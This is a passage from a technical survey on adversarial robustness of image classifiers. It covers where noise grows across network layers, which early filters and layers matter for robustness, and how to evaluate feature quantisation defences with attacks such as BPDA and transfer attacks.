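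They traced the jump to the direction of the attack's perturbation. For each residual unit, they computed the linear map that best describes its response to small changes and found which directions it stretches. The late units stretched fewer directions than the early ones, but by the last unit the perturbation was closely aligned with the direction stretched most. Counting the directions a layer can amplify, or bounding its amplification, would not have revealed this alignment.

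Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured amplification more broadly in *A Few Large Shifts*, using four networks on each of three datasets under four attacks. At each stage they divided the squared change by the number of features, then computed how much the result grew from one stage to the next. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth, so amplification tends to concentrate in a few places. But the largest step occurred most often at the first stage in only two of the twelve cases, both VGG networks on large photographs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was most often the final step, from the last features to the class scores.

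These results weaken the claim of Sridhar and colleagues but do not refute it, because neither study measured adversarially trained networks in this way. Yun and colleagues also did not divide by the size of the clean features, so a stage that produces larger numbers appears to amplify the disturbance, which may explain why the class scores stand out. Dividing by feature size can also mislead. ReLU cannot enlarge any change, but *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) concludes that it amplifies errors, because the paper's sensitivity ratio rises at ReLU layers and falls at convolutions. If that ratio is relative to feature size, the rise may only mean that ReLU shrinks the clean features more than it shrinks the disturbance.

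### What early filters look like in robust networks

Studies of filter weights do find something unusual in the first layer, but it isn't noise amplification. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the 3×3 kernels of 71 robust models from RobustBench with those of the same architectures trained normally. On CIFAR-10, the kernels differed most in the last fifth of the network and in the first convolution. The early difference disappeared when the comparison included kernels from the second layer.

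In the first layer of almost all the robust models, many filters had turned into weighted sums of the colour channels at a single pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that, together with ReLU, such filters act as thresholds. If a pixel's weighted sum falls below the threshold in both the clean and the attacked image, the output is zero in both, so the disturbance is gone. They plotted the difference between clean and attacked activations for one robust WideResNet-34-10, and several filters had removed the disturbance from whole regions, such as the cat or the background. The evidence is mostly visual and comes from a few filters and one image.

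Sridhar and colleagues say they agree with Gavrikov and Keuper that the first layer is important, and add that the second appears just as important. But the first layer removes disturbances according to one paper and amplifies them according to the other. The papers also disagree, less directly, about the second layer. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each kernel by its largest weight before comparing shapes, so their comparison would not have shown a difference in scale alone.

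Thresholding could explain why the largest weights rise with ε in ResNet-18. For a given sum of weights, a kernel's largest weight is highest when all the weight is on one pixel. Nine weights of 0.1 and a single weight of 0.9 have the same gain, but the second kernel scores nine times as high on the measure that Sridhar and colleagues used. Plotting the ratio of the largest weight to the sum would test this.

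Other studies describe the early filters of robust networks as smooth, meaning that neighbouring weights have similar values. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. Adversarial training lowered the average over the convolutional layers from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet, but in ResNet-50, the closest relative of ResNet-18, it rose slightly from 18.35 to 19.96. When random pixel noise was added to images, the first-layer outputs of the robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while those of the normal AlexNet became rougher. Chen et al. concluded that most noise removal happens in the lower layers.

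*Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) and *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also found smoother first-layer kernels in robust models with CIFAR-sized 3×3 filters. This finding is in tension with Gavrikov and Keuper's account, because a kernel with one large central weight is not smooth. Both kinds of kernel may occur in the same layer. Most of the evidence comes from inspecting small samples of kernels by eye.

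Smooth filters block fine-grained noise because changes of opposite sign in neighbouring pixels cancel. If the nine pixels under a kernel of 0.1s change by +0.03 and −0.03 in a checkerboard, the output moves by only 0.003. An attacker can instead raise all nine pixels by 0.03, which moves the output by 0.027, the most the kernel's gain allows. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* found that attacks on robust models rely on changes like this, which vary slowly across the image. Smoothness therefore protects much better against random noise than against an attacker who knows the network.

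*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested the effect of smoothness by taking trained networks and adding to each first-layer weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours, without retraining. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under PGD, with attack strengths converted to approximate values of δ.

| Network | Clean | δ ≈ 8 | δ ≈ 15 | δ ≈ 23 |
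|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Normal training, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial training, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing made the normally trained network slightly more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by more than 22 points. It made the adversarially trained network less robust to attacks near the strength used in its training, and more robust only to much larger changes. The method also scales up the weights of kernels that are already smooth, turning nine weights of 0.1 into nine weights of 0.9, so some of the damage may come from features that no longer match the stored normalisation statistics. Smooth filters are associated with robustness, but smoothing a network's filters after training adds little robustness.

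### Would amplification be a reason to round there?

Even if the first two layers amplify most, a quantiser placed just after them receives a disturbance they have already enlarged. With β = 8 and evenly spread features, tripling a change of 0.025 raises its chance of crossing a rounding boundary from 20% to 60%. If a layer triples the clean features as well, a smaller β compensates. If it enlarges the disturbance more than the clean features, rounding would work better before that layer than after it.

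If the later layers amplify little, which is a premise of the argument, they need less protection. This weakens the possible reply that rounding after an amplifying layer protects everything downstream. The meaning of "second layer" also changes, from a single convolution in the filter plots to the whole block layer[0] in the rounding experiments on WideResNet-28-10.

Gavrikov and Keuper's thresholds are a better reason to round early. A filter that turns many features into exact zeros creates a cluster that the scaled floor preserves. Of the two networks, only ResNet-18 can benefit, and only if the quantiser comes after ReLU.

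The best way to choose where to quantise is to measure the disturbance at each candidate point in the adversarially trained network itself. This involves attacking the whole network, recording clean and attacked features at each point, and computing the normalised distance D that Lin and colleagues used after a first layer. Dividing D at one point by D at the previous point shows how much the layers between them amplify the disturbance relative to the clean features. Repeating the measurement with random noise of the same size would separate sensitivity to noise from sensitivity to attack, and repeating it at each ε would test whether the early layers amplify the disturbance more as training strength rises.

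The useful measurements for the quantiser itself are the size of the change in units of the step, the share of features whose rounded value changes, and the ratio of D after rounding to D before. If the attack took the quantiser into account, a ratio below one means that rounding at that point shrinks the disturbance. A smaller disturbance in the features may still not reduce the number of misclassified images, because the later layers may ignore some changes and respond strongly to others. Testing whether it does requires experiments that change one layer at a time, by retraining it or injecting noise, and record the effect on accuracy.

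## Choosing the layer by experiment

Claims about early layers often combine three ideas: that early layers enlarge a disturbance most, that a network has to learn robustness there, and that they are the best place to round features. Each idea needs its own experiment. Measuring the disturbance at every depth shows where it grows, retraining part of a network shows where the network has to learn robustness, and altering the features of a finished network shows where rounding works best. There is good evidence that networks for small images must learn robustness in their early layers. The evidence on where disturbances grow is mixed, and little evidence supports rounding in early layers.

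### Retraining part of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, first trained whole networks either conventionally, on clean images, or adversarially. They split each network into six modules wherever the spatial resolution drops, reset some modules to random weights, and retrained those using the other method while keeping the rest frozen. If retraining only the early modules on attacked images makes a conventional network robust, its late modules did not need to change. On CIFAR-10 they used two ResNets and two VGG networks, trained at ε = 8 and tested with 200 steps of PGD.

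The networks were robust only if their early modules came from adversarial training. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. Retraining only the late modules of a conventional network on attacked images did not make it robust. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the dividing point through ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer added the most robustness, but no single layer was enough. Robustness rose over about seven layers and then levelled off.

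In the ResNet-18 layout for CIFAR images, the first seven layers would cover conv0, layer1 and half of layer2. But Siddiqui and Breuel used the same ResNet design for every dataset, including the early downsampling meant for large photographs. Their CIFAR-10 feature grid would have been 4×4 by the seventh layer instead of 16×16, so features at that depth already summarise large parts of the image.

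The later modules mattered more on the larger photographs of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, than on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and Breuel also tested a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 4 on the full ImageNet, where the middle modules had a large effect too. They suggest that larger objects require features that cover more of the image. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

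A similar experiment showed less benefit from the first few layers. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) added a control for the effects of resetting by comparing reset layers retrained adversarially with the same layers retrained on clean images. In one test, they kept the early layers of an adversarially trained ResNet and retrained the rest on clean images. Keeping up to the first quarter of the layers gave no gain in robust accuracy over a network trained entirely on clean images.

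The loss under attack did fall, and Bakiskan and colleagues base their conclusion about early layers on that drop. They point out that a network can be wrong with very different degrees of confidence. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.49, its cross-entropy loss is 0.71, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6, although both answers are wrong. The loss can therefore show partial progress that accuracy misses, but lower confidence in wrong answers does not help a defence that is judged by robust accuracy.

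Robust early layers are not enough on their own, because later layers trained on clean images can make the network vulnerable again. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that robust early layers can secure the whole network if they are "sufficiently connected" to the rest.

Layers also differ in relevant ways other than depth. In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar apply partial adversarial training to the batch normalisation layers. Bakiskan and colleagues had to let the stored means and variances keep updating even in frozen layers, because clean and attacked images produce different statistics. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2024) avoids assumptions about depth by identifying the layers most critical to robustness and adversarially fine-tuning only those.

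Two studies suggest that conventional training does not leave early layers as fragile as these experiments imply. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) found that shallow layers become robust early in ordinary training and then lose that robustness, although it tested natural corruptions, not attacks. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) classified images from the intermediate features of a conventionally trained ResNet-18, with 80.01% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy, compared with 78.48% and 50.74% for adversarial training. If the attack targeted only the network's usual output, the 46.1% is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who targets the intermediate features directly.

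### Injecting noise during training

Instead of resetting layers, one can disturb their features during training and see which placement gives the most robust network. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, did this with noise that follows the gradient. Training already computes the gradient of the loss at every layer, so they store it and add a scaled version to the layer's features on the next forward pass:

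$$r_m\leftarrow(1-a)\,r_m+\frac{s}{k}\,\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|_p}$$

Here $r_m$ is the noise at layer m and $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's features. The constant a controls how fast old noise fades, s sets the size of the noise, and k is the number of rounds for each batch. Dividing by the gradient's norm leaves only its direction. The network receives clean images throughout training, and the noise is removed afterwards.

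Liu and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with noise in different sets of layers. Robust accuracy rose as they extended the noise from the first layer to the first four, then fell when they added noise to more layers. When they added noise to one layer at a time, robustness fell steadily with the depth of that layer. Pairs of layers some distance apart worked better than adjacent pairs, and the best pair that included the first layer was layers 1 and 4.

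The comparison between layers used only a one-step attack, so the ranking might not hold under PGD. The method is much weaker against PGD. At δ = 8, VGG-16 trained this way had 91.7% clean accuracy but only 28.9% accuracy under PGD, whereas ordinary PGD training gave 83.1% and 41.4%.

The experiment's design also favours early layers. Noise added at layer 1 passes through every later layer, so all of them can learn to tolerate it, whereas noise added at layer 13 trains only the few layers after it. The result shows that a disturbance should enter at an early layer during training, but not that early layers amplify it. Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument has the same limitation. Their bound multiplies the noise at layer 1 by the weights of every later layer, so a large effect on the output could come entirely from amplification in those later layers.

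The best layer differs under other training methods. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) placed random noise in one layer at a time of a small network. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, noise worked best in the first two convolutional layers. With noise in layer 2 and an attack of size 0.10, accuracy was 54% when the noise was correlated between features, 37% when it was independent but varied in size, and 26% when it was independent and equal in size. The error from a uniform quantiser is most like the last kind, at least when features fall evenly between boundaries.

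By contrast, *IB-RAR* (2023) found that the last few layers were usually the best place for a training penalty based on the information that features carry. This is weak evidence against early layers. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the best layer reached only 6.13% robust accuracy without adversarial training.

### Measuring the disturbance at every depth

Lin and colleagues measured the normalised distance D, the size of the disturbance relative to the clean features, at the input of every convolution in a quantised VGG-16. D increased with depth, and did so faster when the network used fewer bits. Because this network rounded its features throughout, the increase reflects amplification by both the layers and the quantisers. D also measures the accumulated disturbance rather than how much each layer added.

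*QUANOS* (Panda, 2020) uses the same ratio and calls its value at layer $l$ the adversarial noise sensitivity, $\mathrm{ANS}_l$. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was highest in the middle of the network, at layers 5 and 7, so the relative disturbance did not keep growing with depth.

As a check, Panda switched off random features in individual layers and measured accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell sharply for layers 5 and 7. With 99.99% of the features switched off, it was still about 31% for layer 15 and 28% for layer 17. This shows that the network depends more on the middle layers than on layers 15 and 17, but the middle layers may be just as important for clean images.

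A layer can have a high ratio because earlier layers amplified the disturbance. If three successive layers have ratios of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.66, the third has the highest ratio, but it increased the relative disturbance by only 10%, while the second tripled it.

Panda's results give a rough estimate of the growth from one layer to the next, because a formula converts each ratio into a number of bits. The first convolution of VGG-19 received 9 bits and the second 4, which correspond to ratios of about 0.44 and 0.75. No layer received fewer than 2 bits, or a ratio of about 0.88. After about 30 epochs of training, most of the growth in this network had therefore happened by the second convolution. This is some of the best evidence that early layers amplify most, but it conflicts with measurements by Yun and colleagues and by Rothauge and colleagues.

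This result comes from only one conventionally trained network under a one-step attack. Batch normalisation may also account for part of the early rise. Subtracting the mean makes the clean features smaller but does not change the difference between clean and attacked features, so the disturbance looks larger relative to the clean features.

In vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them, the difference between clean and attacked features grows mostly in the later layers. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, attacked a 12-layer model and compared its clean and attacked features using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The features stayed very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in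 layers 3 to 8 and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11. The attack aimed to make the final features match those of a different image, so we would expect some late divergence.

Islam and colleagues nevertheless recommend intervening early. Their defence finds features that are important only for attacked images and scales them down in earlier layers, before their effect spreads. They report 77.8% accuracy on attacked images without retraining. They seem to have prepared the attacked test images in advance, so an attacker who targeted the modified network might do better.

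### Why late growth is compatible with decisive early layers

Early layers are decisive because they determine which features are available to later layers. If each layer only multiplied the disturbance by a fixed factor, a layer's position would not matter, because halving the factor of any one layer would halve the disturbance at the output.

Suppose the early layers can pass on either a robust feature or a fragile one. The robust feature differs by 1.0 between cats and dogs, and the fragile one by 0.1. An attack can shift either by 0.2. The later layers multiply all differences by ten to give cats and dogs clearly different scores.

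With the robust feature, the two classes end up 10 apart and the attack moves an image by 2, less than the 5 needed to reach the midpoint, so it fails. With the fragile feature, the classes end up only 1 apart and the attack still moves the image by 2, so it succeeds. Only the network with the robust feature is robust, even though the late layers amplify the disturbance equally in both.

This would explain why retraining the late layers does not help on CIFAR-10. Rescaling the fragile feature cannot make the difference between classes larger than the attack. Late layers have to amplify small differences to classify images, so they also amplify an attack that imitates those differences. Looking for the layer that amplifies the attack most could therefore lead to a late layer even when the early features are the problem.

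Siddiqui and Breuel's plots of features fit this account. In a conventional ResNet-50, clean and attacked features already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they overlapped closely at every block. Compressing hundreds of dimensions into two for the plots can distort distances, but Siddiqui and Breuel saw the same pattern with three compression methods.

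### Where to round

Rounding could work poorly in early layers even if those layers are where a network should learn robustness. Adversarial training can replace a fragile feature with a robust one, but a quantiser can only discard detail from existing features. Later layers could in principle do the same rounding themselves, so adding a quantiser cannot raise the best robust accuracy they could achieve. It can help only if the network's actual later layers fall short of that accuracy.

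Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, study this theoretical best. An earlier method measured how far an attacker must move two images before a layer gives them identical features. A layer that never does so counts as perfectly robust, since later layers could undo whatever it did. Early convolutions usually output far more values than they take in, so this method reveals little about them. Wang and Cullina first project the features randomly onto fewer dimensions to compare how useful different layers' features are to a robust classifier.

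Siddiqui and Breuel's plots also suggest a problem with rounding features in adversarially trained networks, the kind Sridhar and colleagues used. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacks that still succeed against these networks probably turn one ordinary set of features into another. If so, the attacked features do not look unusual, and rounding them to the nearest typical value would not restore the originals.

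*QUANOS* does use layer measurements to decide how coarsely to round. It starts with a network of 16-bit precision, trains it for 20 to 30 epochs, and measures the ratio in every layer under a one-step attack at δ ≈ 13. It then sets the number of bits in layer l to

$$k_l=16-\mathrm{round}(16\cdot\mathrm{ANS}_l)$$

and trains the network to the end at this mixed precision. A layer with a ratio of 0.4 gets 10 bits, and one with 0.9 gets 2. The rule applies to both weights and features.

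This rule rounds the first layer finely, keeping 9 bits in the first convolution of both networks Panda tested. The ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100, kept 8 and 7 bits in the next two convolutions and only 2 or 3 from the eighth onwards. This is nearly the opposite of placing a coarse quantiser after the first block. It also puts the coarsest rounding where the relative disturbance is largest, although Lin and colleagues found that rounding after a first layer reduced only small disturbances. Panda reasons that coarse rounding disrupts the gradients used to craft attacks, which may protect the network only from attackers who rely on them.

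Panda reports that *QUANOS* is 3 to 4 points more robust than networks with 8 bits in every layer. Robustness is measured by the drop from clean to attacked accuracy, which also shrinks if clean accuracy falls. The clean accuracy of *QUANOS* was 0.7 points lower than the 8-bit network's on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points lower on CIFAR-100, which may explain part of the gain. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy dropped by 37.5 points at δ = 8, compared with 43 for a 16-bit network.

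The attacks were also limited. PGD took seven steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 14/255 from its starting value, so without a random start it could not use the full limit in the tests at δ = 16 and 32. In *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021) criticise *QUANOS* for using only white-box attacks, which are computed with full access to the network, and for ignoring the damage that quantisation itself causes.

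Song and colleagues chose the precision of each layer's weights based on the layer's gain and the gain of the rounding error. In an adversarially trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, layers 1, 2 and 32 received four bits each, while the others received two or three. The network kept 81.8% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% before rounding and 19.8% when every layer used evenly spaced 3-bit weights. Its accuracy under white-box PGD was 48.6%, slightly above the 46.8% before rounding. Rounding weights is different from rounding features, but the result suggests that the first two layers can be unusually sensitive to lost precision.

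Of these methods, *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to adding a quantiser after training. It alters features as the network runs, without changing the weights. It records features for clean and attacked images, then uses a second neural network to find the units that best distinguish the two. If a unit is active only under attack, *DeepProv* sets it to zero. It moves other selected units to a value typical of clean images, which resembles a quantiser with a single level.

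Ben Hmida and colleagues say that repairs to early layers help most, but their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 suggest that repairs to middle layers help most. The table uses their layer numbering and shows accuracy under attack when they repaired one layer at a time. The average covers all six attacks they tried.

| Repaired layer | One-step | PGD | Square (no gradients) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
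| None | 11.1% | 7.2% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 0 | 14.3% | 11.1% | 21.5% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 13.0% | 25.9% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 60.7% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 58.2% | 46.2% | 20.9% | 28.3% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 7.6% | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| 6 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% |

Layer 3 was best against three of the six attacks, and layer 0 against none. The evidence favouring early layers comes mainly from much smaller, fully connected networks. In a three-layer network for handwritten digits, repairing layer 0 raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 65.8%, while repairing either of the other layers left it below 12%.

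These figures probably overstate the protection. Ben Hmida and colleagues tuned each repair to the attack they then tested, and for ResNet-18 they added a detector that applied the repairs only to images that looked attacked. They also appear to have computed the attacks on the unrepaired network. The ResNet-18 had only conventional training, so the best layer may differ in a robust network.

A direct way to choose the layer is to place the same quantiser after each block of an adversarially trained network in turn and compare robust accuracy, as Sridhar and colleagues did. However, a block could score best merely because rounding there hides the most gradient information from the attacker.

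## Attacking a quantised network

Comparing quantisers at different blocks is fair only if the attack works as well on the quantised network as on the original. Plain PGD works less well on the quantised network because it relies on gradients, which the quantiser blocks.

### Why PGD stops moving

The quantiser Q is a staircase. Between two boundaries its output is constant, so its slope is zero. At a boundary the output jumps and has no slope, and gradient software usually returns zero there too. Write h for the features that enter the quantiser and z = Q(h) for those that leave it. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss l with respect to the image x:

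$$\nabla_x l=J_h(x)^{\top}\big(Q'(h)\odot\nabla_z l\big)$$

Here $J_h(x)$ holds the rate at which each feature changes with each colour value, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Since Q′(h) is zero for every feature, the product is zero. A quantiser placed after a whole block lies on every path from the image to the class scores, so no gradient can bypass it through a shortcut.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so when the quantiser makes the gradient zero, the image never leaves its random starting point. However many steps the attack runs, the test then measures only accuracy under random noise. Lin and colleagues found that a normally trained Wide ResNet classified 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under random noise at δ = 8, but only 1% under PGD. Adding a very fine quantiser would hardly change that network's predictions, yet its measured accuracy under plain PGD would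 rise to about 91%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out that rounding an undefended network's class scores extremely finely makes every gradient zero or undefined without removing any adversarial examples. An attacker can still find them by deleting the rounding step, or by estimating gradients from the change in scores between nearby images. This kind of apparent robustness is called gradient masking.

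### Early defences that rounded the input

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, reduces the number of levels per colour and smooths the image, then flags the image as an attack if this changes the network's answer. Lin and colleagues also measured accuracy on squeezed images, using 5 bits per colour and a 2×2 median filter. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under PGD from 56% to 64% at δ = 2, but only from 1% to 2% at δ = 8.

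Thermometer encoding rounds each colour value to a level and writes that level as a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, where the number of ones gives the level. Buckman and colleagues designed the encoding to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because the encoding has no useful gradient, Buckman's team built their own attack for encoded images. Under that attack at δ = 8, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

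*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of this robustness came from masked gradients. There was already reason to suspect this in the original results, where adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, without any information about the encoded network, cut accuracy from 80% to 67%. Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding directly, replacing each digit with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30% with adversarial training and from 50% to 0% without it.

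Adversarial training without thermometer encoding keeps about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which meant the network never trained on the strongest examples. A quantiser added after training avoids that particular problem. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes another attack on thermometer encoding. The attacker trains differentiable substitutes for the defended network and uses them to make adversarial examples.

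The closest precedent for a quantiser is bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values. Athalye and colleagues broke it on ImageNet by treating the rounding as the identity function when they computed gradients. They found masked gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, and broke six of the seven completely.

### BPDA on a single feature

Athalye and colleagues' method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), changes only the gradient calculation. It replaces Q′ with the slope of a smooth function that resembles Q. For rounding, the simplest choice is the identity, which has slope 1. Chen and colleagues also used BPDA on rounded pixels.

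In a toy network, a single colour value p gives the feature h = 2p, a quantiser with β = 8 turns h into z, and the loss is z². The attacker changes p in steps of 2/255 to raise the loss. The exact gradient is 2z × 0 × 2 = 0 because the quantiser's derivative is 0. BPDA replaces that derivative with 1, which gives a gradient of 4z.

| Step | p | h = 2p | z = Q(h) | Loss | Exact gradient | BPDA gradient |
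|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.183 | 0.366 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.381 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 0 | 1.5 |

The first step does not change the quantised value, because the feature is still below the boundary at 0.375. BPDA keeps moving the feature in the same direction, and the second step takes it across the boundary. Plain PGD would have left the feature at 0.175.

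The identity is a sensible substitute because the staircase rises by 1/β for every 1/β of input, so its average slope is exactly 1. The floor's downward shift of half a step does not affect the slope. But the substitute is wrong over distances shorter than a step, and Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. Giving both networks 20 iterations may therefore favour the quantised one.

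Using the real quantiser in the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both directions, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against another defence. The gradient of the later layers depends on the features they receive. In the toy network, this gradient is 2z, so it changes with z.

In code, BPDA takes one line. Lin and colleagues compute h + (Q(h) − h) and tell the software to treat the bracketed term as a constant. The expression evaluates to Q(h), but its gradient is that of h.

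### Attacking the network without its quantiser

A transfer attack avoids differentiating through the quantiser's step function. The attacker removes the quantiser, runs ordinary PGD on the remaining network, and feeds the resulting images to the quantised network.

Transfer attacks are often weak. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two networks with the same architecture, trained from different starting weights, can have quite different internal features. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't usually disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. They can be strong when the attacker has a nearly identical network that is easier to attack. A quantiser added after training creates this situation, because the network has the same weights with or without it.

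Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, put transfer attacks first in their recommendations for defences that run an optimisation on each test image. The advice also applies to a fixed quantiser, which runs no such optimisation but, like those defences, modifies a finished network. If the examples that fool the original network still fool the quantised one, quantisation has not helped, and this test needs no gradient through the quantiser.

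The choice of which images to transfer can determine whether a defence appears to help or harm. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it fails to find an adversarial example. It often fails on a robust network, so many of the transferred images are unaltered. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this with a defence that inserts an extra layer, based on a differential equation, into an adversarially trained network. The original network kept 53.9% accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at δ = 8. With the extra layer, accuracy was 60.9% on the images AutoAttack returned when run on the original network. When they instead transferred the images with the highest loss, including those that had not fooled the original network, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the original network's.

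Even a careful transfer attack does not account for the quantiser, so its results are biased in the defence's favour. PGD searches for an image with a high loss on one particular network, and almost any change to that network will tend to lower the loss on that image, whether or not the changed network is more robust. Croce and colleagues found a clear example in a defence that adjusts each image before classifying it. The original network had 49.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The defended network had 56.0% under a transfer attack but 43.8% under a direct attack with BPDA.

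One can also estimate this bias for a quantiser by making adversarial examples on the quantised network with BPDA and testing them on the original. If they weaken about as much as examples transferred from the original to the quantised network, a mismatch between the networks could explain the apparent gain in robustness.

### Strengthening the attack

Sridhar and colleagues report results under both BPDA and a transfer attack, which is a reasonable start. Several additions can strengthen the attack, each addressing a different weakness.

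BPDA with the identity gives every feature the same slope, even though only features near a boundary can cross it. Croce and colleagues suggest trying several substitutes. One possibility for an evenly spaced quantiser is

$$g(h)=h+\frac{a}{2\pi\beta}\sin(2\pi\beta h),\qquad g'(h)=1+a\cos(2\pi\beta h)$$

with a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 this is the identity. At a = 1 the slope is 2 at the boundaries and 0 midway between them. With β = 8, a feature of 0.36, just below the boundary at 0.375, gets a slope of about 1.7, and a feature of 0.30 gets only 0.2. But the slope is the same on both sides of a boundary. A feature of 0.38 also gets a steep slope, which helps if the attacker wants to lower it and misleads if the attacker wants to raise it.

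Averaging gradients over many slightly different images is another way to smooth out jumps. Tramèr and colleagues used it against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest features in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output jumps whenever the selection changes. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at δ = 8. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at every step of the attack reduced this to 0.16%. With a quantiser, all the exact gradients would be zero, so the attacker would have to average BPDA gradients or differences in loss.

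The gradient can also vanish at the network's output. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If the network gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the difference can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, multiply all the class scores by a positive constant before computing the attack's loss. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the predictions stay the same, but a suitable constant restores the gradient. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with binary weights from 26.98% to 0%, whereas 20 restarts of plain PGD only reduced it to 17.91%.

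Rescaling must be combined with BPDA, because a staircase function's gradient is zero wherever it is defined, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Rescaling also helps much less on adversarially trained networks. On an adversarially trained, full-precision ResNet-18, it lowered accuracy from 48.73% to 47.17%, while a badly chosen constant of 0.1 weakened the attack and left accuracy at 61.27%. Still, the 1.6-point drop is as large as the gain one might hope for from a quantiser.

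Other losses avoid the same problem. The margin loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest other score. The "difference of logits ratio" divides one difference between scores by another, so the scale of the scores cancels. No loss is best for every network. On the same adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD was slightly weaker with the ratio (49.73% accuracy under attack) than with cross-entropy (48.73%).

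The number of steps and restarts can matter even more. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined, an ensemble of varied networks, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at δ ≈ 2.6 after attacks of 10 steps. They lowered this in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three restarts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
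| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

A different attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers. Against a quantised network, the attacker can start closer, from the image that the transfer attack has already found. If the attacker runs BPDA from there and keeps the best image seen, the result cannot be worse than that of the transfer attack alone.

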